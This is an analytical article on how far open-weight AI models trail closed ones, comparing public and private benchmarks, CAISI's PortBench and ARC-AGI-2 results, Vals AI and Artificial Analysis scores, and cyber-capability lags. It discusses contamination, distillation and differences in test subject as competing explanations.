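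Few recent open-weight models have results on private benchmarks. A reader noted that the latest one with an official ARC-AGI-2 score was Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. CAISI had tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same puzzles, but Ihle was reluctant to include its results because CAISI ran the models differently from the official tests. Ihle agreed that an official score of around 40% to 50% for DeepSeek V4 Pro would add some data points showing a lag of about five months, measured from closed models of November 2025, and others showing a lag of eight or nine months. Together these would probably have lowered the private estimate. The trend lines are also smoothed averages, so the estimate for May 2026 depends partly on models released months earlier. If the lag had begun to shrink that spring, the private line would have reflected it only gradually.

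The lag on real work may be longer than 8 to 10 months. Developers train on the kinds of task that appear in tests, including private ones, if only because tasks with checkable answers are convenient for both training and testing. Ihle and the co-author suspect that open-weight developers benefit more from this, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. They call this speculation, and they can't test it with their data.

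### The two groups contain different tests

Even with perfect data, the difference between the two lags would not measure contamination. In a fresh-set replication such as GSM1k, the old and new questions are of the same kind, so a lower score on the new ones has few possible causes. Here the public group is mostly exams in math, science and general knowledge, plus some programming, while the private group includes coloured-grid puzzles, trick questions about everyday situations, long stories, research mathematics and software tasks that can take a person hours. Open-weight models could be further behind on the private group because its tasks are harder or more unusual, and they might still be further behind even if the evaluators had published every question years ago.

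Ihle and a co-author tried to separate the two explanations by grouping the benchmarks by skill. The reasoning tests showed the longest lag, but all three are private, so the lag could be due to either the subject or the secrecy. They think secrecy probably matters more. They also note that the public and private groups show nearly the same trend over time despite sharing no benchmarks, which suggests that public scores still contain useful information about ability.

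The size of the difference also makes it doubtful that contamination and tuning explain all of it. By the rough conversion used earlier, they would have to inflate open models' scores by ten percentage points more than closed models' on every public test to hide four months of lag. On GSM1k, the figure for the best open-weight model of 2024 was only about one point. That test may have missed some of the inflation, but ten points on every test is still a lot. If the effect were half that size, hosting, luck, self-reported scores and differences in subject would have to explain the other two months.

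A better comparison would use published and secret questions from the same benchmark. WeirdML could provide one, since Ihle has described six of its tasks and kept the rest secret. If open-weight developers had trained on the six, their models should trail closed ones by less on those tasks than on the rest. The comparison would be imprecise with so few tasks, and models have already nearly solved at least one of the six. ARC-AGI has far more puzzles, and its public and semi-private ones are of the same kind.

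### Kimi K3 and the trend since May

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, seven weeks after Ihle and the co-author published. It was soon clear that its lag depended heavily on the test. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared it with the closed models just above and just below it on two scales:

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag in July 2026 |
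|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI (preliminary estimate by scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | more than 7 months |

The last figure follows from early FrontierMath results by Epoch AI, in which Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The order is what one would expect if public scores were inflated, since FrontierMath is private. But a model that is good at programming and weaker at math would produce the same pattern without any leaked questions, and scaling01 points to this explanation. Tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's models are strong at these. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but scaling01 considers none of the 35 a serious test of mathematics. An older Epoch AI result, as reported by Aigazine,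 also put Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind on FrontierMath's easier tiers.

Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, could also make the lag longer on some tests than on others. Mowshowitz thinks Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 heavily on output from Claude, partly because the model often identifies itself as Claude. Mowshowitz argues that models trained this way do well on common tasks and on tasks that resemble benchmarks, but worse on rarer ones. A private test made of unusual tasks would then show a longer lag even if the training data contained no benchmark questions. GLM-5.2's results fit this only in part. It generally did worse on tests that are harder to train for, but it came second on Vending-Bench 2, which surprised Mowshowitz.

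The lag that Ihle and the co-author found to be growing up to May may have stopped growing soon afterwards. In July, Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and most likely six, and judged this to be the shortest lag so far. This was an overall judgment based on public scores and users' reports, made before Moonshot had released the weights. The lag also seems to have shrunk on at least one private benchmark, WeirdML, from more than 11 months in the summer of 2025 to probably six or seven in June 2026.

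## Government evaluations that include unpublished tests

To compare public and private benchmarks, Ihle and a co-author had to use scores that many evaluators had produced in different ways. CAISI, the US government's evaluation center, runs every model itself, on public tests and some unpublished ones. On 1 May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, a closed model then about eight months old. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own figures as showing that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

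If inflated scores explained the whole difference, the correction to the lag would be six months, more than the four months between the public and private lags. But DeepSeek itself claims a lag longer than two months, and CAISI's choice of tests would lengthen the measured lag even if no model had seen a test question.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025.

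### Nine tests, two of them held out

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and describes two of them as held out and uncontaminated. One is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although some of these puzzles may have leaked through earlier testing. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published.

In a PortBench task, the model must rewrite a working command-line tool (a program that people operate by typing) in another programming language. For example, it might have to turn a Python program that renames files into a Rust program that does the same. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

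These are CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closed models, in percent:

| Test | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held out) | software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
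| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on science and math, and is somewhat behind on SWE-bench Verified. It is far behind on both held-out tests, which would be expected if its public scores were inflated. But it is also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI does not count that test as held out, and describes it as public in its later report on GLM-5.2, so the use of unpublished tests can't explain every large gap. DeepSeek's 32% score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to predict its results on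 the rest.

### The one-parameter model

That statistical model is a form of item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks, whereas CAISI applies it to single tasks. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI uses Epoch AI's S-shaped curve without the slope parameter. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each task with one number, its difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and still predicted results well.

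The formula becomes easier to interpret in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)

A fixed increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by the same factor, whatever the task. CAISI sets the scale so that 200 points roughly triple the odds and 400 points multiply them by ten, as in chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. The model closest to DeepSeek in the table is GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that scores 749.

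DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5, which puts it eight months behind the closed frontier. With about 200 more points it would match Opus 4.6, and the lag would be two months. If GPT-5 is also at about 800, the closed frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months before GPT-5.5's release, or about 54 points a month. CAISI's error margins are under 30 points for each of the three models, so sampling error is far too small to explain a 200-point difference, but those margins don't cover the effect of choosing different tests.

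### How the choice of tests changes the total

A rough way to put a single benchmark on this scale is to convert both percentages to odds, take the natural logarithm of their ratio, and multiply by about 174 to get points.

| Test | Opus 4.6 v DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in log-odds | Points on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 60% v 44% | 0.65 | 112 in favour of Opus |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% v 74% | 0.28 | 48 in favour of Opus |
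| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% v 97% | 1.03 | 180 in favour of DeepSeek |

The conversion exaggerates small differences near 100%. DeepSeek's lead on OTIS-AIME-2025 converts to more points than Opus's lead on PortBench, although the math test has only 30 problems, so five percentage points equal one and a half problems.

The conversion also treats every task in a benchmark as equally hard, which makes the difference in ability look too small. Suppose both models are sure to solve 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and neither can solve another 15%. Opus then solves 76% of the remaining quarter and DeepSeek 56%, a difference worth 158 points, compared with 48 for the whole benchmark. This is one reason CAISI can find an overall gap of 199 points even though the rough conversion gives no more than about 120 for any test that Opus wins.

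CAISI estimates the models' abilities from all the individual tasks together, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. If only the nine tests in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each get a fifth of the weight, because each is the only test in its domain. PortBench would get a tenth and each math test a fifteenth. Together, the three tests on which DeepSeek trails Opus most would have half the weight. The real weights are somewhat different because CAISI fitted its scale to 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

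In a one-parameter model, two models that attempt the same tasks rank in the order of their weighted share of tasks solved. A weighted average of the percentages therefore shows which way a choice of tests pushes the result, though not by how many points on CAISI's scale:

| Tests counted | Weighting | Opus 4.6's average lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | equal for each test | 4.8 |
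| All nine | equal for each domain | 7.7 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | equal for each domain | 4.0 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond as well | equal for each domain | 0.6 |

Weighting domains equally is reasonable, since otherwise three school math contests would count for a third of the total. But it increases Opus's lead by more than half. Removing the held-out tests cuts the lead by about half, and removing the hacking challenges as well almost eliminates it. On the other six tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6, which agrees with CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's figures.

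### The lag by DeepSeek's own account

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", rather than two. The company reports that the model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, it came close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. Using DeepSeek's estimate, the difference to be explained is two to five months rather than six.

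Part of that difference comes from how the evaluators ran the tests. SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, is in both sets of results. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, but CAISI measured 74% and 79%. Leaked questions can't explain why the gap is wider in CAISI's runs, since both evaluators used the same benchmark. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its agent software and its token limit. DeepSeek used its own agent software and allowed up to 500 steps per task. A developer can make sure its model works well with its own software, while CAISI uses the same general-purpose agent for every model. The wider gap could also be chance, because the standard error on DeepSeek's score in CAISI's run is 2.8 points.

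The two sets of results also cover different benchmarks. CAISI's comparison includes both tests that DeepSeek chose to report and tests missing from DeepSeek's report. Selective reporting shortens the apparent lag even if every score is accurate. DeepSeek did include some unflattering results. On Apex, a small set of very hard competition problems, it reports 38.3% for V4 Pro, 54.1% for GPT-5.4 and 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are as large as the one on PortBench.

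### PortBench against SWE-bench Verified

Comparing CAISI's two software tests comes closer to isolating the effect of secrecy, because CAISI ran both and only PortBench is unpublished. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified contains more inflation than a closed model's, DeepSeek should trail that model by more on PortBench. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 adds scores for Opus 4.8, so there are three closed models to compare with:

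| Closed model | Its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Its lead on PortBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 | 16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 34 |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by far more on the secret test than on the public one, and the difference is much too large to be chance. It trails Opus 4.8 by nearly the same amount on both. Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek is 11 points larger on the secret test, but the standard error is 7 or 8 points, so there may be no real difference.

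The gap between the two closed models changes almost as much from one test to the other. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and loses to it by 17 on PortBench. Perhaps GPT-5.5 is better at translating programs and Opus at fixing bugs. Or Anthropic's score on the public test may be inflated, since OpenAI found that Opus 4.5 could recite some of the official fixes. Whatever the cause, the gap between two models can shift by more than 20 points between programming tests even when neither model is open-weight. The PortBench results are compatible with DeepSeek's public scores being more inflated than those of the closed models, but we can't use them to measure how much more.

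PortBench is also imprecise. DeepSeek's score has a standard error of 5.4 points. If Opus 4.6's is about 4, like Opus 4.8's, then the 16-point gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek could be from 3 to 29 points.

### A private test with an interested examiner

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench or check its tasks for mistakes without CAISI's help, and CAISI is not a neutral party. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI abroad among CAISI's focus areas. The center has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*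 lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the center's duties.

CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. This protection is real but limited, because CAISI had known since its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software engineering and cyber, and could have predicted roughly which domains would show large gaps. There is no sign that it chose domains to produce large gaps, and a government agency has obvious reasons to test hacking skills.

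CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and it scored 90% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek reported 90.1%. The close match makes it unlikely that a badly configured copy of the model caused the low scores, a problem that is harder to rule out when evaluators rent a model from another company. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so the match is little evidence that CAISI's agent software suited the model on PortBench or the hacking challenges.

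The published results do not always favour American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, and in CAISI's cost comparison it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. However, CAISI may not publish everything it finds. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government.

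Other evaluators can check one of the held-out results, since the ARC Prize Foundation has the same ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on them. Its figures would not match CAISI's exactly because CAISI averages the scores differently. CAISI could also let a foreign partner run PortBench. It already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, for example on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

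The math tests have a different weakness. They are too easy, with every model in CAISI's table scoring at least 90% on all three. CAISI notes in its July report that its math scores were 5–10% lower without an answer format recommended by Z.ai, so the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. Under the one-parameter model, all these models should solve nearly every problem, so the results hardly affect their estimated abilities, regardless of math's nominal weight. The overall result therefore depends more on the tests with large gaps between models. But harder math problems might not have helped DeepSeek, judging by its own results on Apex.

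### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. According to NIST, the American lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, though still the best Chinese model up to that point. It gave no lag in months, but its scores show how much a lag would have depended on the subject:

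| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Opus 4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (math) | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on the math test than GPT-5, which was three months old, but lower on the software and cyber tests than Opus 4, which was more than five months old. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are both public, so a Chinese model had already shown DeepSeek V4 Pro's pattern of strong math and weak software and hacking skills on published questions.

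In an assessment completed on 8 July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. That six-month lag agrees with Ihle's results on WeirdML and is almost three months longer than the lag on the Artificial Analysis index. Most of CAISI's tests are public, however, so secrecy alone does not explain why its estimate differs from the index.

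CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, but it changed its tests in between, so the two estimates don't show that the lag shrank. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, which had shown one of the largest gaps, and added ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. That left PortBench as the only held-out test of general capability among the nine, and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 43.8%. The improvement in CAISI's overall rating must have come from other tests, such as the hacking challenges, on which GLM-5.2 scored 39% against DeepSeek's estimated 32%.

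Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. But GLM-5.2 also fell short of Z.ai's description on public questions, scoring 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's releases shows no later assessment of an open-weight model's general capabilities. The center's work on Kimi K3 and its September assessment of GLM-5.3 covered only cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites the GLM-5.3 assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests of the model. There is no comparable government estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

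### Chinese models and open-weight models

CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag American ones, which is slightly different from how far open-weight models lag closed ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the two lags are nearly the same because the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best American models were closed. But CAISI's comparison would group an American open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo, with the closed American models, and a closed Chinese model with the open-weight Chinese ones.

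The distinction between open-weight and Chinese models mattered in 2025. According to CAISI, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks in Cybench, compared with 40.0% for both DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking and 46.9% for the closed Opus 4. On that test, open-weight models therefore trailed closed ones by less than Chinese models trailed American ones. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2% and gpt-oss 42.6%, so the Chinese models were the right ones to represent the open-weight frontier there.

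## Whether the subject of a test matters more than its secrecy

*How far behind are open models?* reports that in May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Inflated public scores would produce that difference, but so would private benchmarks that happen to test the skills in which open-weight models are weakest. If the subject of the tests explains most of the difference, contamination hides little of the lag, which instead varies by type of work.

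Two kinds of test can help separate the explanations:

| Kind of test | If inflated scores explain the difference | If the subject explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Private test of a skill open-weight developers train heavily | large gap | small gap |
| Public test of a skill they neglect | small gap | large gap |

The private test is more informative, because a developer that neglects a skill may not tune its models to the public benchmarks for it either. Explaining the gap by a test's subject also becomes circular if we call a skill neglected because open-weight models score badly on it, since no score could then count against the explanation.

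A forecast made before the results avoids this problem. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo models, predicted in February that open-weight models would stay close in coding, where GitHub supplies plenty of data and a program can check the answers (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert, 2026). In April, he expected them to struggle in specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where more of the training data is private (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert, 2026).

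### Kimi K3 on private tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and two independent evaluators, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, ran it on private questions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description page, quotes these Vals AI scores, in percent:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpFin v2 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
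| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 |

CorpFin tests whether a model can find answers in credit agreements about 200 pages long. Kimi K3 nearly ties with Fable 5 on CorpFin and easily beats the other two closed models, but it trails in legal research. That gap doubled when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Opus 5 scored 55.3% in legal research, according to *Hidden Capabilities Revealed*, by the investment firm Gradient (2026).

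An eleven-point gap need not mean a long lag. Among the closed models in the table, Fable 5 was the first to reach 44.2% in legal research and the first to reach Kimi K3's score on CorpFin, and it was only about five weeks older than Kimi K3. By the backward-looking definition, the lag was therefore about five weeks on both tests. A closed model missing from the table may have reached 44.2% earlier, which would make the legal lag longer.

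Kimi K3 appears to do worse in medical coding and mortgage taxes. Gradient reports that it ranked 18th of 76 models on Vals AI's MedCode and 33rd of 90 on MortgageTax, while Opus 5 led both. Moonshot's page includes neither test. We can't tell from a rank how many points or months Kimi K3 was behind, but since 32 models ranked above it on MortgageTax, some of them were probably much older. Gradient concludes that open-weight models match the frontier in procedural work and lag in expert judgment. This conclusion suits Gradient's business, since the firm invests in companies that adapt open-weight models with their customers' own expertise.

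The result hardest to explain with inflated scores comes from AA-Briefcase, a new and fully private benchmark by Artificial Analysis. Each task gives the model a large set of files, from which it must produce work such as a spreadsheet or presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501). On the usual chess formula, the 31-point difference means that Fable 5's work would win about 54% of direct comparisons against Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 also met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

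Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, had a rating of only 816, so Moonshot's open-weight models went from far behind to nearly level on a private test within three months. However, Kimi K3 took almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

### What Kimi K3 doesn't know

Kimi K3 had a clearer weakness in factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks 6,000 questions in six domains, and a model loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Kimi K3 an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 51%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

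- Kimi K3 answered 46% correctly, which leaves 54%.
- It gave a wrong answer to 51% of those, or about 28% of all the questions.
- Its index is therefore 46 − 28 = 18.

Gradient gives Fable 5's accuracy as 61% and its index as 40, which implies that it answered 21% of all the questions wrongly, or about 54% of those it failed to answer correctly. So when Fable 5 didn't produce the correct answer, it was about as likely as Kimi K3 to give a wrong answer rather than none, and it scored higher because it answered more questions correctly.

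Kimi K3 answered 70.1% of the software engineering questions correctly but only about 38% of those in law, health and business. This fits Lambert's forecast, but the software questions may be easier. Checking this would require Fable 5's scores by domain.

### Earlier Kimi models on Vals AI's tests

Older results from Vals AI show that a private test doesn't necessarily put an open-weight model at a disadvantage. The first Kimi K2 did fit the explanation that public scores are inflated. Vals AI (2025) found that it ranked in the top ten on two public benchmarks, one in math and one in programming, but on none of the firm's proprietary ones. It did worst on law and better on finance.

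The pattern did not hold for the next version. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists the model's rank on four of the firm's own tests and eight public ones. On average, the model placed 43% of the way down the rankings on the firm's own tests and 48% on the public ones. Its best result was eighth of 41 on CaseLaw, a private legal test, and its worst was 30th of 37 on SWE-bench, a public programming test. Either explanation would predict the opposite, though ranks from lists of different lengths are a crude measure.

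In January 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took first place among open and closed models on CorpFin, a private test, by about two points, according to Vals AI (2026). Vals AI also reports that Kimi K2.6 came sixth on the second version of CorpFin in April with 68.2%, 0.2 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

One weakness of these results is that Vals AI ran Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 on Moonshot's own service, so Moonshot received the questions. There is no sign that the company trained on them, and closed developers receive the questions too. But Kimi K3's tie on CorpFin would be stronger evidence if Moonshot had never had access to the test.

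DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were far behind closed models on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, even though programming is a heavily trained skill. The idea that a test's subject matters more than its secrecy fits Kimi K3's results well, but it doesn't account for the PortBench results.

Some of the difference between published and private results also comes from the software around the model. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test, using Moonshot's own agent software. Gradient writes that Vals AI measured 80.9% for the same model, 7.4 points lower, with the software it uses for every model. On DeepSWE, another programming test, the software made little difference. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's software and 67.3% with the software used for the official leaderboard.

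### Large gaps on public tests

Kimi K3 scored 43.5% on the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam and Fable 5 scored 53.3%, both without tools, according to Moonshot's own page. Gaps this large should be rare on public tests if inflated scores are the main reason open-weight models look strong on them. Humanity's Last Exam requires expert knowledge, so the result is consistent with the one on AA-Omniscience. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 44.5%, so the best closed models don't all share Fable 5's advantage.

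The gap in cybersecurity was much larger. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the public test of attacks on Chrome, and on The Last Ones, a private simulation of an attack on a company network. They switched off the closed models' safeguards, so refusals had little effect on the scores. The average for the leading American models on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

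| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | public | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| The Last Ones (steps completed, of 32) | private | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 earned 42% of the leaders' score on the public test, ExploitBench, and completed 60% as many steps as the leaders on the private one. The two scales aren't comparable enough to conclude that the public gap is larger, but a test clearly doesn't have to be secret to show a large gap. However, ExploitBench was almost like a private test, because it was only a few months old and Moonshot had little time to tune a model to it.

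The result also counts against the idea that open-weight models do well wherever a program can check the answer. A program can easily check whether an attack on a test system worked, yet Kimi K3 did badly at this. Developers' choices about what to train for probably matter too. A month later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and advertised its ability to find software flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, but did less well on other security and coding tests.

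That result could reflect tuning to a single benchmark. CyberGym is also a poor test for ranking the best models. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI suspects that models are already near the highest possible score, because about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the given flaw.

### Lags in hacking and furniture assembly

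Epoch AI also computes a version of its index for cybersecurity alone. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. That placed it between GPT-5.4, released in March, with 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, with 162. From this, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the highest closed-model score had since risen to 171, but warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

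The index mixes public and unpublished test items. In June it included AISI's own challenges, internal tests by companies such as OpenAI and the security firm XBOW, and public sets such as Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench. OpenAI reports results on its internal tests for its own models, so those tests probably add nothing to GLM-5.3's score. A lag measured with this index therefore can't show how much secrecy matters.

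AISI's estimate relies entirely on its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025. It compared models on two kinds of test:

| Open-weight model | Lag on 70 short tasks | Lag in simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
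| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) | just under 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) | more than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

Each short task tests a specific skill, such as breaking a code or attacking a website. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these tasks at all four difficulty levels. In the simulated networks, a model must plan and carry out a long series of steps by itself. AISI considers the longer lag there weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it didn't optimise for them.

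AISI compares release dates, while Lee and Barry count back from October. If we count from GLM-5.3's launch in August instead, the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index was about four months, the same as GLM-5.2's lag on AISI's short tasks. The lag on AISI's private tests of short hacking tasks is therefore no longer than the lag on an index that includes many public tests. Task length seems to matter more than whether the task has been published.

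Epoch AI found a similar lag in a very different skill. Its IKEA benchmark tests how well models reason about 60 photos from the assembly of three pieces of furniture. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September, and that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. It doesn't say in its summary whether the photos are public. If each photo counts as one question, a score near 80% has a standard error of about five points. The top score rose by about that much each month, so the lag could easily be two months longer or shorter.

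### Benchmark focus and robustness

Lambert accepts part of both explanations, regarding the Chinese developers' models as strong and not merely overfitted. But Lambert also thinks these developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they need to look close to the frontier to raise money and win users. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 drew many complaints that it was tuned to benchmarks, though Lambert notes that faults in Alibaba's own service may have caused some of the model's odd behaviour.

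Lambert also thinks closed models are more robust and generally more useful than open-weight models with similar scores (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). Users notice the difference in long sessions, where they have to clear an open-weight model's working memory and start again more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. This is an experienced user's opinion, and Lambert says benchmarks don't capture these qualities well. But Lambert builds open models and advocates for them, so the opinion is not partisan.

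Lambert's account of how developers get their training tasks suggests why the lag would differ between subjects. The richest American developers pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces with automatically marked tasks. Developers with less money, many of them Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Open-weight models would then be close to closed ones in older subjects and further behind in new ones, even if nobody trained on test questions. Lambert adds that Chinese developers can keep up on any test that an environment can imitate.

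That last point makes the two explanations hard to separate. A model trained in an environment full of credit agreements could do well on CorpFin without having seen its questions, much as Olmo 3 did on new murder mysteries. But the model's CorpFin score would be a poor predictor of how well it handles employment contracts.

### Distillation as a cause of narrow strength

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could produce the same pattern, as Mowshowitz argued about GLM-5.2. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3.

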